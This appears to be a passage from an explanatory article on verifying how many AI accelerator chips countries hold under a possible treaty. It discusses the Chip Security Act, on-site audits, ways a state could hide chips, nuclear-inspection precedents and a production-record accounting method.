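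The technology for checking a chip's location seems within reach. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says that working prototypes exist on H100s and that Nvidia has called software location checks "technically feasible to develop." According to Newsroom America, Congressman Foster said Nvidia gave a similar assurance privately but never put it in writing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips across its data centers in a similar way. But Alphabet is guarding against thieves and controls both the chips and the servers. Under a treaty, the government that hosts the chips might have the most reason to fake the signal.

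The Chip Security Act that eight House members introduced in May 2025 would have required chipmakers to include location technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The broader version that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for a "chip security mechanism," which can be software, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman quotes a passage that includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. This option matters for stored chips because an auditor can count them whether or not they have power.

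Rehman objects that "periodic" audits are too weak. An owner that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating chips away beforehand. New START was meant to prevent this by requiring only 32 hours of notice and letting inspectors wait until they had landed to name the site.

Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism, while the 2025 bill gave it 180 days. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years.

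The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed to attach it, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years.

On 30 November, without waiting for the law to require it, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Such software can help account for running chips, but someone would still have to count the boxed ones in person.

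### Easy and hard violations

The difficulty of catching a violation depends mostly on whether inspectors know about the site.

| What the owner does | What could expose it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs chips at a known site and declares them stored | Full slots on the "empty" list, a high meter reading, or empty crates | Easy |
| Declares chips stored but runs them at a secret site | Empty crates in the declared store | Easy to detect, but the chips' location remains unknown |
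| Fills crates with scrap under copied labels | A bench test of a random sample | Moderate |
| Calls a reserve a spare pool | Failure rates and repair records | Easy for a large reserve, hard for a small one |
| Runs undeclared chips at a secret site | Satellites, if the site is large, and informers | Hard |
| Keeps undeclared chips in a secret store | Production records and informers | Hardest |

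Sampling can't help with the last two. The inspectors choose their 300 crates from a declared list, so they can't choose a crate that isn't on it. Country A could keep another 100,000 accelerators in an undeclared warehouse, and inspectors could open every crate in every declared store without finding anything wrong.

A storage building need not be conspicuous. If a crated rack takes up two square meters, 1,000 of them would cover 2,000 square meters before allowing for aisles, which is less than a third of a soccer field. The servers alone would draw about 140 megawatts when running, but in storage the racks would need little more than a locked building with lights.

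The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, at first concentrated on the facilities that countries declared. Baker recounts that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system with agreements that make it much easier to investigate suspect sites, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version of this system. New START didn't provide for such investigations. Its Type Two inspections could cover formerly declared sites, but not sites a country had never declared.

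Tips might be harder to get for stored chips than for installed ones. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs and interviews as relatively simple and based on precedent, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Hundreds of people might know about a hidden data center, including builders, electricians and utility staff, while a hidden warehouse needs only a few guards and drivers.

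### Working back from production

Production records could narrow the gap, because every chip in a secret store came out of a factory. The calculation resembles a company's stock check:

chips made or imported − chips exported − chips certified destroyed = chips the country should have

Suppose the records show that Country A has received 1,000,000 accelerators, exported 50,000 and destroyed 50,000. It should have 900,000. If it declares 808,000, then 92,000 are missing, enough to fill nearly 1,300 racks. The records don't show where the missing chips are, but the other side can ask Country A to account for those 92,000.

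*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors locating each chip once, at the factory or in an initial inventory, and monitoring it from then on, over searching for secret data centers. Such data centers may be hard to detect, and a training run can now be split among many small sites. The chip supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor.

The register works best for chips made after monitoring begins. The identifiers of a rack's 72 chips can be entered when it leaves the assembly plant, so the register would show from the start if the rack never reached a declared site. No one kept a common record of older chips as they changed hands. Epoch AI searched public sources and could not identify the owners of about 4.5 million of the world's chips. Governments could demand invoices and customs records, which would help, but a 2% error in Country A's million deliveries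 would be enough to hide 20,000 accelerators.

Smuggling makes the national totals less reliable. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Sales records list such chips under another country, which would then seem to have a secret store while China's declared total looked complete. To count the chips that China makes for itself, the United States would have to trust Chinese factory records or station its own inspectors at the plants.

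The Chip Security Act could supply part of the missing history. The committee's version lets the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the United States. Rehman wants the records to be compulsory because they could later help verify a treaty.
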